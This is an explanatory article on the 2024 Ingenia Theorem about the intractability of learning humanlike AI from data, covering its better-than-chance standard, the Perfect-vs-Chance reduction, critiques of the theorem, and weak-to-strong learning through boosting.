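# The better-than-chance standard in the 2024 proof that humanlike AI cannot be learned from data

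## What the 2024 theorem counts as approximately humanlike

The Ingenia Theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem takes to solve. It concerns attempts to build artificial intelligence by gathering examples of what people do in various situations and having a computer search for a program that behaves in roughly the same way. According to the theorem, no practical method can carry out that search, whatever form of machine learning it uses. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published the theorem in September 2024 in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a paper mainly about their own field. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, a view known as computationalism, but deny that engineers can therefore expect to rebuild it in a machine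 any time soon.

The 2024 theorem needs a definition of "humanlike" that is precise enough to calculate with, and the one it uses is very weak. A program passes if it is somewhat more likely than a random guess to produce behaviour that a person might. Whether this standard is high enough to count as "sufficiently humanlike" depends on the details of the definition, and is a separate question from whether the proof is correct.

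### Dr. Ingenia's task

The paper's argument uses an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly sample pairs of a situation and a person's behaviour in it. The samples contain no measurement error, irrelevant detail or bias, unlike the text that real developers scrape from the internet. Dr. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

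The samples come from a probability distribution, 𝒟, which fixes how often each situation arises and how often each behaviour follows it. In the story, 𝒟 is the human distribution, meaning the situations people actually meet and how they behave in them. In the formal problem, 𝒟 only has to be a distribution that one can sample from. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to this step, arguing that the proof works only if 𝒟 is allowed to have nothing to do with people.

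Van Rooij and colleagues represent every situation as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complex situations can be. With n = 20 there are 2²⁰ possible situations, a little over a million. A page of typed text, at eight bits per character, needs an n of around 20,000. Behaviours are also strings, of some fixed length m, and B is the set of all of them. For each situation s, a subset B_s contains the humanlike behaviours, meaning those that people may display in s. B_s is always smaller than B, so in every situation at least one behaviour counts as not humanlike.

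The program Dr. Ingenia is looking for has to fit in memory, so its description can be no longer than a limit, K. When n is large, any realistic limit rules out the crudest solution, a table listing one acceptable reply for every situation. Such a table would fit on any laptop at n = 20, but at n = 100 it would have more than 10³⁰ entries. Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and try again with a larger K. According to the 2024 paper, anyone who expects machine learning to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full breadth of human ability) is assuming that the method will keep working as K grows. The problem is also set up so that a program meeting the standard is guaranteed to exist.

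Dr. Ingenia is largely free to choose the programming language, as long as it can express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines (devices that move between a limited number of internal states). The authors think human cognition probably requires a more powerful language, but the proof does not depend on that assumption.

### The pass mark

In its informal version the task is to find an algorithm whose behaviours are approximately like 𝒟, "for some meaning of 'approximate'". The authors settle that meaning by comparison with guessing. If a program ignores the situation and picks a behaviour from B uniformly at random, the probability that it hits a humanlike one is |B_s|/|B|, the number of humanlike behaviours divided by the number of all behaviours. This is the chance level. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm, A, has to beat it by a margin ε(n), the advantage:

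Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A's output is humanlike when the situation s is drawn from 𝒟, so common situations count for more than rare ones. The whole condition is the better-than-chance standard.

The formula makes sense as written only because the paper assumes, for simplicity, that the number of humanlike behaviours is the same in every situation. The probability on the left is averaged over randomly drawn situations s, but |B_s|/|B| on the right is not, so it must have the same value for every s. Suppose instead that one situation allowed four humanlike behaviours out of eight and another allowed only one. Chance level would be 50% in the first and 12.5% in the second, so there would be no single chance level to compare A with. Real situations presumably differ in this way (an open question invites more replies than a yes-or-no question).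 Averaging the chance level over situations would repair the formula, but the paper keeps the simpler version.

Suppose, for example, that there are eight possible behaviours, two of which are humanlike in any given situation, and that n = 20. Chance level is then 2/8, or 25%. If the advantage is ε(n) = 1/n², it adds 0.25 percentage points, so the pass mark is 25.25%. If all of the roughly one million situations are equally common, a random guesser gives a humanlike reply in about 262,000 of them, and Dr. Ingenia's program needs only about 2,600 more to pass.

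A human scores 100% on the same test by definition, because B_s contains everything people may do in s. In the example, a program can pass even if it gives a reply no human would give in almost three out of four situations.

With a larger repertoire of behaviours, the pass mark can drop much further. If behaviours are strings of 30 bits, there are about a billion of them. If a thousand of these are humanlike in each situation, chance level is roughly one in a million. The same advantage of 1/400 then makes up nearly the whole pass mark, so a program passes if it behaves like a human in about one of every 400 situations. Such a program does thousands of times better than guessing but fails to behave like a human 99.7% of the time.

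The learning method also does not have to deliver such a program every time. Dr. Ingenia works from random samples, and an unlucky batch may lead to a useless program. The theorem therefore requires only that the method succeed with probability at least δ(n) over the random sampling. If δ(n) = 1/n, then at n = 20 a method meets the requirement even if 19 runs in 20 fail. It is easy to confuse δ with ε, since both are modest minimum probabilities, but δ concerns how often the method yields a passing program, while ε concerns how well a passing program performs.

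Together, these pieces make up the problem called AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from 𝒟, the task is to find a program no longer than K that, with probability at least δ(n), meets the better-than-chance standard.

### What "non-negligible" allows

The theorem requires only that ε(n) and δ(n) both be non-negligible. A function f(n) is non-negligible if there is some fixed number d such that f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. The definition limits how fast the advantage can shrink as n grows and situations become more complex, so no single figure such as 0.0025 is negligible or non-negligible in itself.

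The standard sets no upper limit on the advantage over chance. A constant advantage of 0.4 is non-negligible because it never shrinks. The table shows four possible advantages in the example where chance is 25%.

| Advantage ε(n) | Pass mark at n = 20 | Pass mark at n = 100 | Non-negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 65% | 65% | yes |
| 1/n | 30% | 26% | yes |
| 1/n² | 25.25% | 25.01% | yes |
| 1/2ⁿ | 25.0001% | 25%, to 28 decimal places | no |

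The theorem holds for arbitrary non-negligible functions, so it covers the program that must reach 65% as well as the one that must reach 25.25%. The paper's description of the requirement as matching human behaviour "slightly better than chance" fits only the least demanding cases. The only upper limit on ε is that no program can be right more than 100% of the time, so in the example the advantage cannot exceed 0.75.

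The theorem draws the line at 1/nᵈ because of how many tests are needed to detect an advantage. Telling a program with advantage ε from a random guesser takes a number of tests that grows roughly as 1/ε². At n = 100, an advantage of 1/n² takes about a hundred million tests, which is feasible for a computer. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ takes about 10⁶⁰, so nobody could ever observe the difference.

### What "intractable" means

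Complexity theorists make the same kind of distinction for running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than nᶜ for some constant c, where n is the size of the input. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it and intractable if none does. Because the distinction is about growth, intractable problems can be easy when the input is small. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Dr. Ingenia may well succeed for trivially simple situations, but the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life.

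The proof also allows for every candidate program to run in polynomial time. The difficulty it describes is finding the right program, which would remain hard even if human thinking required little computation.

In the 2024 proof, "intractable" means NP-hard. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is 3SAT, in which the task is to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of simple conditions. Checking proposed values is quick, but no known method finds satisfying values quickly in every case. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP.

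Nobody has proved that such algorithms do not exist. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. (Because Dr. Ingenia's method relies on random samples, the theorem strictly needs a version of the conjecture that also covers algorithms that use randomness.) Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the odds at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding a faster algorithm for 3SAT. The algorithm's running time, roughly exp(n/√log n) according to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), still grows faster than every polynomial, so the result refutes neither P ≠ NP nor the Ingenia Theorem.

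The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a more artificial problem that was already known to be intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that creating systems with humanlike or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy". They also apply the better-than-chance standard to existing systems. However impressive these systems look, they say, they deviate substantially from human behaviour and fail to meet even this low standard.

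## Why the authors chose so low a standard

The authors set a weak standard because they are arguing that something cannot be done. They reason that if no practical method can produce a program that beats a random guesser by even a quarter of a percentage point, none can produce a convincing imitation of a person, which they think would have to do better than that.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their aim as a "reliable lower-bound" on the real difficulty of building humanlike AI from human data. A lower bound is a figure that the true value cannot fall below. For example, a driver who has 300 kilometres to cover and never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour needs at least three hours, and traffic or roadworks can only add to that. Similarly, the authors give Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has, and infer that the real task must be at least as hard. Three of them, Patricia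 Rich, de Haan and van Rooij, had used a similar approach with Wareham in *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), which analysed an idealised version of the problem that cognitive scientists face when they infer mental processes from behaviour.

### The five idealisations

The 2024 paper sums up Dr. Ingenia's advantages over a real engineer in a list of five:

- (a) random, unbiased sampling
- (b) clean data
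- (c) a free choice of method, which need not even be machine learning
- (d) a low requirement: only a modest probability of producing a program that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance
- (e) a guarantee that some program meets that requirement

The proof assumes considerably better data than real engineers have. They do not know exactly which person produced each item, what situation prompted it, or where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

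Engineers who are free to use any method could build a mind piece by piece, with separate programs for capacities such as language and perception. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this cannot get around the theorem. If engineers could efficiently build all the parts and efficiently join them, the two stages together would be an efficient method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

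Idealisation (e) assumes that some program within the size limit can pass. Without this assumption, Dr. Ingenia could fail simply because no such program existed, however good the method was. Dr. Ingenia could in principle find a passing program by testing every program up to the limit, but with a limit of only 1,000 bits, that would mean testing about 10³⁰¹ programs.

The low pass mark is part of (d), which the authors call "an extremely low bar". Their summary of it is a little loose because it refers to a probability "slightly higher than chance" of producing a suitable program, and there is no chance level for producing programs. Formally, this probability, δ(n), must be non-negligible. Allowing a low probability is a smaller concession than it looks, because a method that works in one run out of 20 has a 99.4% chance of working at least once in 100 runs, and Dr. Ingenia can identify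 a successful run by testing each program on fresh samples. The concession that matters for humanlikeness is how well the program has to perform.

Olivia Guest, one of the six authors, made the same case to the public in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*. She said that even with "every advantage, every benefit of the doubt", an engineer would have no way to achieve what the big technology companies promise.

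### Why a lower standard gives a stronger result

The argument from the theorem to humanlike AI has two premises:

1. Every sufficiently humanlike program meets the better-than-chance standard.
2. No tractable method reliably produces a program that meets the better-than-chance standard.

It follows that no tractable method reliably produces a sufficiently humanlike program. Any method that did would also produce programs that meet the standard, which contradicts premise 2.

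If the authors had proved only that no tractable method can produce a program that behaves like a human in 95% of situations, an engineer could reply that 90% is good enough, which the proof would not cover. If they then extended the proof to 90%, the engineer could settle for 80%. A pass mark of 25.25%, where guessing scores 25%, leaves almost no lower standard that still beats guessing. The authors also don't have to say how humanlike a program must be, as long as everyone agrees that the answer is above 25.25%.

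A low pass mark, by contrast, weakens a claim of success. An engineer would impress nobody by announcing a program that scored 25.25%, but a score of 95% would be a major achievement.

A stronger claim of impossibility is also easier to refute. A critic could disprove the claim about 25.25% with a practical method for producing poor imitations of people, while disproving the claim about 95% would require a practical method for producing very good ones. The authors accept this risk, and even say that existing AI systems fail the standard.

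The authors mainly dispute the claim that machine learning will inevitably lead to AGI. They treat building AGI as a search through the space of possible programs, and point out that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if the searcher has a procedure that finds the target in a realistic amount of time. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable therefore has to show that such a procedure exists, which is impossible if premises 1 and 2 are both true. The conclusion allows that an unreliable method might still find a humanlike program by luck, but that possibility doesn't make AGI inevitable.

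### The contrast with perfect emulation

Other arguments against AGI use a much higher standard. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport had replied to the first edition, which made the same core argument.

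In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reconstructs Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which starts from the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. This requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can build predictive mathematical models of complex systems. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. They ask for similar precision from self-driving cars, which they think need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides.

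Rapaport replies that AGI may not need perfection. A self-driving car can be worth having even if it causes some serious accidents, as long as it causes fewer than human drivers do. He also distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps a system takes, from simulation, which only has to reproduce the results. Two programs may sort the same list by different steps. Many AI researchers aim only at simulation. And since people differ in intelligence, human-level ability is a range, and Rapaport (crediting his colleague Stuart Shapiro) says that an AGI only has to get within it.

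This reply does not work against the 2024 argument. The better-than-chance standard applies only to a program's output, so a program can pass regardless of its internal steps. The output does not have to be perfect, or even good. An engineer who agrees with Rapaport that imperfect AGI would be enough still needs a program that does noticeably better than guessing.

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith argue from the limits of known mathematics to a limit on all mathematics. They compare their conclusion to the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no proof of that kind. They respond to the suggestion that someone might invent a new kind of model by saying that leading physicists have ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. The 2024 paper is also less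 open to this objection, because its theorem covers every polynomial-time method, known or unknown, provided the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems are true.

In one passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith also reject imperfect models. They write that "an approximation of the workings of a complex system is predestined to fail", because its errors grow exponentially. Rapaport answers that people can often solve particular cases of a problem that is intractable in general. This objection applies to the Ingenia Theorem, and lowering the standard for success does not answer it.

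### Does every humanlike program pass?

Premise 1 has exceptions under the formal definition, although it sounds obvious. A real human, the clearest test case, scores 100% by definition and so passes whenever chance level plus the advantage is at most 100%.

The largest possible advantage over chance depends on how many behaviours count as humanlike. If seven of eight possible behaviours do, chance level is 87.5%, so the advantage can be at most 12.5 percentage points. An advantage of 1/n² is well within that limit at n = 20, where it equals 0.25 percentage points, but a constant advantage of 0.4 would require a success rate of 127.5%.

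In a more extreme case, behaviours are strings of 30 bits and all but one of the billion or so possible strings are humanlike. Guessing then falls short of 100% by only about one in a billion. If the required advantage over chance were 1/n², a human would fail until n reached 32,768, or more than a page and a half of text. From that point on, a human would always pass, because the paper keeps the length of behaviours fixed while n grows. If behaviours also grew longer with n, and all but one were still humanlike, the gap between chance and 100% could shrink faster than any non-negligible advantage. Humans would then fail in all sufficiently complex situations.

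These cases weaken the argument only slightly. Idealisation (e) excludes any case in which the pass mark is above 100%, since no program could reach it. These cases are also unrealistic, because most long strings of bits are gibberish, so in realistic situations chance level should be low and a human should pass easily.

Premise 1 is harder to defend for a program that is as capable as a person but does not behave like one. The paper's conclusion covers both "human-like" and "human-level" systems, but the standard measures only whether people might behave as the program does. If a chess program finds moves no human would play, those moves do not count in its favor. Rapaport, for example, does not regard replicating human cognition as the goal of AI.

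The low standard helps the authors here. In the example where chance level is 25%, a highly capable program would fail only if, in almost three-quarters of situations, it did something no human would do. Such a program is conceivable (it might communicate entirely in its own code), but most people who hope for human-level AI expect it to answer many ordinary questions in ordinary ways.

The size limit, K, raises a different problem. Suppose K is one megabyte and the shortest humanlike program is one gigabyte. That program behaves well enough to pass but is too long to count as a solution. Idealisation (e) allows this, because it guarantees only that some program within the limit beats chance, and a crude one-megabyte program might do that. A method that finds humanlike programs whenever it has enough memory could therefore fail at this K, and its failure would not be evidence about whether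 humanlike AI is feasible.

Dr. Ingenia can always buy more memory, so the argument should be about values of K large enough to hold a humanlike program. The proof still holds under this restriction. It uses the learning method to detect cases in which a program within the limit gets everything right, so it applies even to a method guaranteed to work only in those cases.

### A necessary condition, not a sufficient one

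With these qualifications, a program that fails the better-than-chance standard is not humanlike. Premise 1 requires only this, and the argument does not depend on the converse, that a program that meets the standard is humanlike.

The standard would be absurd as a sufficient condition for humanlikeness. Suppose a program answers greetings with "hello" and picks a behaviour at random in every other situation. If greetings make up 1% of situations and chance level elsewhere is 25%, the program behaves like a human 25.75% of the time, enough to clear a pass mark of 25.25%. Many similar programs would also pass.

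The paper's formal problem could confuse readers because it treats meeting the better-than-chance standard as all there is to being humanlike. This doesn't weaken the impossibility argument, but it would matter if an engineer met the standard and claimed on that basis to have built a humanlike AI.

The authors would reject such a claim. They say even a close match to human behaviour would not be enough to make an AI system a good model of human cognition. In remarks published by Radboud University, Guest compares such systems to tide tables. People used the tables to predict high and low water long before they understood what causes the tides, and nobody thinks the tables explain why tides happen.

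### Did the authors make the whole problem easier?

The low standard makes one part of Dr. Ingenia's task easier. The theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty only if no other part of the task is harder than it is in reality. Similarly, the driver's three hours would not be a lower bound if the real road were shorter than 300 kilometres, however light the traffic.

One can check each part by asking whether a method that worked for a real engineer would also work for Dr. Ingenia. A program that behaves like a human 90% of the time also meets a pass mark of 25.25%, so the method would meet her accuracy requirement. Clean data should not be a problem either, because Dr. Ingenia could add realistic noise before applying a method designed for noisy data.

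The size limit is less clearly a concession. In the formal problem, Dr. Ingenia's program can be no longer than K, which may be exactly the length of the shortest program that works. A method that always found an excellent program of twice that length would not solve the problem as the paper states it, though a real engineer would gladly use the method and buy more memory.

In his reply to the 2024 paper, Guerzhoy argues that the authors simplified the task in some ways but did not prove that they had not made it harder in others, so the result is "not a real bound". His main example is the choice of distribution. A method designed for human behaviour might miss any pass mark above chance when the data are unrelated to people, so a lower standard does not answer this objection.

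## Perfect-vs-Chance: the puzzle the proof relies on

The proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses no facts about human behaviour. Its hard cases come from Perfect-vs-Chance, a puzzle about predicting single bits that van Rooij and colleagues call "somewhat unnatural". They argue that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this puzzle. The better-than-chance standard matters at one point in that argument, where the solver has to tell a successful program from a useless one.

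### The two cases

The puzzle comes with a source of random examples. Each example consists of a string x of n bits and a label y, which is either 0 or 1. There is also a size limit, k, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. **Perfect:** some efficient program M of size at most k predicts every label, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. **Chance:** for every program M of size at most k, however slow, Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

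The task is to say which case holds.

The δ in the exponent is a constant between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the permitted excess over 50% shrinks as n grows. It is separate from δ(n), the probability that a run of the learning method succeeds. If n = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, the exponent is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6, and the excess is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over ten billion predictions, the best program in the chance case would average about three more correct answers than a coin toss.

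Although the two cases are very different, they are hard to tell apart because failing to find a good program is poor evidence that none exists. A solver who has tried a billion programs without success may be in the chance case, or may not have reached the right program yet.

### Hirahara's theorem

Shuichi Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this kind of puzzle is NP-hard. Ko had raised the question three decades earlier and had shown that no proof could answer it if the proof would still work when every program could consult some outside source of answers in a single step. This made the question difficult because most proofs in complexity theory are of that type.

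Hirahara's construction starts from secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret bit among several people so that certain groups can recover it by pooling their shares, while any other group learns nothing. With two people, for example, the first gets a random bit, and the second gets the same bit if the secret is 0 or the opposite bit if it is 1. Each share looks random on its own, but comparing the two reveals the secret.

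In the puzzle, the label y is the secret, and the string x contains everyone's shares, each encrypted with a different key. The keys are long random strings, so a program cannot compress them. A program that contains the keys of a qualifying group can decrypt those shares and get the label right every time. A program too short to hold the keys of any qualifying group can do almost no better than guess. To tell these cases apart, a solver must therefore estimate the size of the smallest qualifying group, which is NP-hard.

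Hirahara's construction uses randomly chosen keys, so an efficient solver would yield efficient randomised algorithms for everything in NP. This is one reason the Ingenia Theorem requires the version of P ≠ NP that covers such algorithms.

The original theorem is also stronger than the version in the 2024 paper. In Hirahara's chance case, the limit on accuracy applies to programs of size up to k times n^(1/(log log n)^c), where c is a constant. This factor grows without bound as n increases, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues leave it out and use the same k in both cases. This is valid because a limit that applies to all programs up to the larger size also applies to those of size up to k.

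### Turning a learner into a solver

Suppose that someone had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning. The 2024 proof uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the labels y as behaviours, set the learner's size limit K to k, and let it sample from the puzzle's source.
2. Run the learner many times, with new samples each time.
3. Test each resulting program on further samples that played no part in its training.
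4. Take the program with the highest score. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a program that meets the better-than-chance standard exists within the size limit, so each run of the learner has probability at least δ(n) of producing one. With enough runs, at least one almost certainly succeeds. In the chance case, the learner's guarantee no longer applies, and the learner may produce nonsense or never finish. The solver can stop any run that takes too long and discard any program longer than k. Any remaining program will score about 50%, because no program of that size can do better.

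With n = 1,000 again and a required advantage of 0.001, a passing program is right at least 50.1% of the time, while the best program in the chance case is right at most 50.00000003%. The solver can put the cut-off halfway, at 50.05%, and has to estimate each program's accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random samples can stray from its true value, shows that ten million test samples are enough to judge one program with 99% confidence.

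But the solver has to judge more than one program. If the learner succeeds in only 1% of runs, the chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The solver then has 500 programs to test, and in the chance case a single lucky score above the cut-off would produce the wrong answer. If each program were guessing on ten million samples, this would happen about a third of the time. To keep the total risk below 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 22 million samples per program, or 11 billion in all.

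The number of runs is roughly proportional to 1/δ(n) and the number of samples per test to 1/ε(n)², with a small extra allowance for testing many programs. Both numbers are large, but they stay polynomial as long as δ(n) and ε(n) are non-negligible. The procedure would then solve an NP-hard puzzle in polynomial time, so the learner cannot exist if the usual assumption about NP is correct.

The proof's first step gives the learner data from Hirahara's cryptographic puzzle. The proof therefore needs the all-distributions reading of the theorem, which requires the learner to succeed on every efficiently samplable distribution. Guerzhoy, who objects to this step, says the paper's appendix adopts that reading because it describes a mechanism that learns "regardless of the distribution". On the human-distribution reading, which covers only human behaviour, the learner could fail on the puzzle and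 still meet the theorem's requirement.

### When one situation has both labels

The definition of humanlike behaviour does not quite fit the puzzle. AI-by-Learning requires the set of humanlike behaviours, B_s, to be smaller than the set of all behaviours, B. With only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, exactly one must count as humanlike in each situation. But Perfect-vs-Chance, as van Rooij and colleagues state it, allows a source to give the same x the label 0 on one occasion and 1 on another. B_s cannot contain both labels, because it would then be the whole of B.

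This can happen only in the chance case, because no program could predict every label if the labels varied. Suppose the source decides each label by a new coin toss. No program can predict the tosses, so the correct answer is "chance". But the solver in the proof sketch counts how often a program returns a behaviour in B_s. If both labels belonged to B_s, every program would score 100% and the solver would wrongly answer "perfect".

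The solver can avoid the problem by comparing the program's output with the label that came with each test sample. In the coin-toss example, every program then scores about 50%, as it should. In the perfect case, the two ways of counting give the same result, because each situation that can occur has only one label.

Another solution is to restrict the puzzle to sources in which each string has only one label. The restricted puzzle is still NP-hard, because in Hirahara's hard cases the full set of shares determines the secret, so each string x has only one label. The chance level is then exactly 1/2, and the theorem is unaffected.

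### How much the size limit matters

Hirahara's extra factor resolves part of the earlier worry about methods that find excellent programs of twice the permitted length. Once n is large enough for the factor to exceed 2, no program of that length does well in the chance case, so such a method could still be used to tell the two cases apart and solve Hirahara's puzzle. The argument therefore rules out these methods too.

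It does not rule out a learner with much more memory. In Hirahara's hard cases, the label y depends only on whether x has an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Listing those positions takes n bits, so even in the chance case there is a perfect program only a little longer than x, but it exceeds the size limit.

Hirahara points out that such a rule is easy to find. Each example gives one equation about which positions matter, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for systems of linear equations, solves them. With n = 1,000, about 70,000 examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a rule that predicts at least 99% of labels. It is much harder to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job.

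Dr. Ingenia could therefore handle all of these hard cases by buying enough memory for a program slightly longer than the description of one situation. This weakens the link between the theorem and practical engineering. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for larger values of K, but Hirahara's result establishes hardness only when K is close to the length of the shortest working program, and engineers rarely need a program that short.

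Learning may still be hard without a tight size limit. Hirahara notes that Valiant recognised in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently, whatever the length of the learned program. But those assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a broad class of standard proof methods cannot prove the same thing by NP-hardness unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Even increasing Hirahara's size factor to 1.01n would settle a major open question by showing that if NP contains problems that are hard in the worst case, it also contains problems that are hard on average.

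### Why any pass mark in the gap works

The reduction requires a pass mark that some program can reach in the perfect case and none can reach in the chance case. With n = 1,000, any mark from slightly above 50.00000003% up to 100% works, though marks very close to the bottom of that range require an enormous number of tests. The table shows how many samples the solver needs to test each of 500 programs while keeping the total risk of error from testing below 1%.

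| Pass mark | Advantage over chance | Test samples per program |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0001% | 0.000001 | 22 trillion |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 22 million |
| 51% | 0.01 | 220,000 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 350 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 90 |

The proof is the same in every row. If van Rooij and colleagues had required 99% accuracy, they could have used the same puzzle and the same four steps with much less testing, but the theorem would have been weaker. A critic who thinks "humanlike" should mean 99% accuracy therefore has no reason to object to the proof for using a lower standard.

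The standard can be so low because programs in Hirahara's chance case can beat chance by only a tiny amount. According to Hirahara, most earlier hardness results of this type left a constant gap between chance and the accuracy they ruled out. Suppose the best available result had allowed programs in the chance case to reach 51%. A standard of 50.1% would then have been useless, since a program could meet it in either case, and the proof would have needed a standard above 51%.

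The pass mark cannot be lowered indefinitely. If the required advantage were no larger than the excess that Hirahara's theorem permits, a program might pass in the chance case too. An advantage larger than this excess can still be too small for the proof. For example, 1/n^(log n) is far above 1/2^√n for large n but shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ for every fixed d. The two cases would then differ, but the solver would need more than polynomially many test samples to detect the difference. Requiring ε(n) to be non-negligible excludes such advantages.

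Even a non-negligible advantage may be too small when n is small. If the advantage is 1/n² and the excess is 1/2^√n, the two are equal at n = 256, where both are 1/65,536. The pass mark lies inside the gap only when n is above 256. This does not affect the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows.

The gap is so wide because, in Hirahara's hard cases, a program that lacks the keys of a qualifying group does hardly better than a coin toss, while one that has them can predict every label. To score even 50.1%, a program must contain essentially all the information it needs to score 100%. With human behaviour, by contrast, the program that answers greetings with "hello" and otherwise guesses gets some situations right without containing anything close to a full account of how people behave.

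## Slightly accurate learners and how they are made accurate

Whether slightly beating chance is easier than reaching nearly 100% accuracy depends on how many distributions the learner has to deal with. A standard method can turn a learner that slightly beats chance on every distribution into a highly accurate one. On a single distribution, beating chance can be easy even when high accuracy is out of reach.

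### Weak and strong learning

Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed that an efficient method for learning logical formulas from examples would also crack several well-known public-key cryptosystems. In the late 1980s, as part of this line of work, they defined two levels of success for learners.

Suppose a hidden rule labels every string of n bits 0 or 1. The learner is given the class of rules that the hidden one belongs to, along with random strings and their labels, and must return a program that predicts the labels of new strings. The class is strongly learnable if some polynomial-time learner can reach any accuracy short of 100% for every rule in the class and every distribution of strings. (The time may grow polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.) The class is weakly learnable if some polynomial-time learner can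 reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/p(n), where p is a fixed polynomial, again for every rule and every distribution.

When there are only two possible behaviours, as in Perfect-vs-Chance, chance level is 1/2 and an advantage of 1/p(n) over chance is non-negligible. Weak learning then requires the same accuracy as the better-than-chance standard.

Kearns and Valiant left open whether any classes are weakly but not strongly learnable. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that there are none. His proof gives an explicit method for turning any weak learner into a strong one.

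### Why a simple vote is not enough

The natural way to combine many poor predictors is to let them vote. Suppose 10,001 predictors are each right 51% of the time and err independently. On a typical question, about 5,100 are right, which is 100 more than half. The standard deviation of that number is about 50, so the majority is wrong only when the number falls at least two standard deviations below its average. This makes the majority right about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for 1,001 predictors and 58% for 101.

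Real predictors' errors are not independent. A learner run 10,001 times may return the same program every time, and the majority vote is then right 51% of the time, the same as each program alone. Even when the programs differ, they tend to pick up the same easy patterns and fail on the same hard cases. Schapire credits Kearns with a convincing argument against simply rerunning a weak learner and taking a majority vote.

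The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how much the predictors' errors overlap. Suppose three predictors each miss three examples out of ten. If they all miss the same three, the majority gets seven right, but if no two of them miss the same example, it gets all ten right.

### How boosting works

Boosting is a family of methods that push predictors towards making different mistakes by changing the data they train on. The best-known is AdaBoost, whose design *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) traces back to Schapire's theorem. It works as follows:

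1. Give every training example the same weight and run the weak learner.
2. Raise the weight of the examples that the resulting predictor gets wrong and lower the weight of the others, until each group has half the total weight.
3. Run the weak learner again on the reweighted examples, and keep alternating between reweighting and training.
4. Let all the predictors vote, giving each one a vote of ½ ln((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate on the weighted examples it trained on.

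After step 2, the first predictor scores exactly 50% on the reweighted examples. The weak learner has to do better than 50% on them, so it cannot return the same predictor. It has to find some pattern that the first predictor missed.

The table follows three rounds on ten examples. Each predictor misses three of them.

| Round | Examples missed | Accuracy on weighted examples | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
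| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 79% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 86% | 0.92 |

The second predictor gets only seven of the ten examples right, but it scores 79% on the weighted examples because those seven include the three that now have the most weight. The combined vote gets all ten right. On examples 7 to 9, for instance, the first two predictors outvote the third by 1.07 to 0.92.

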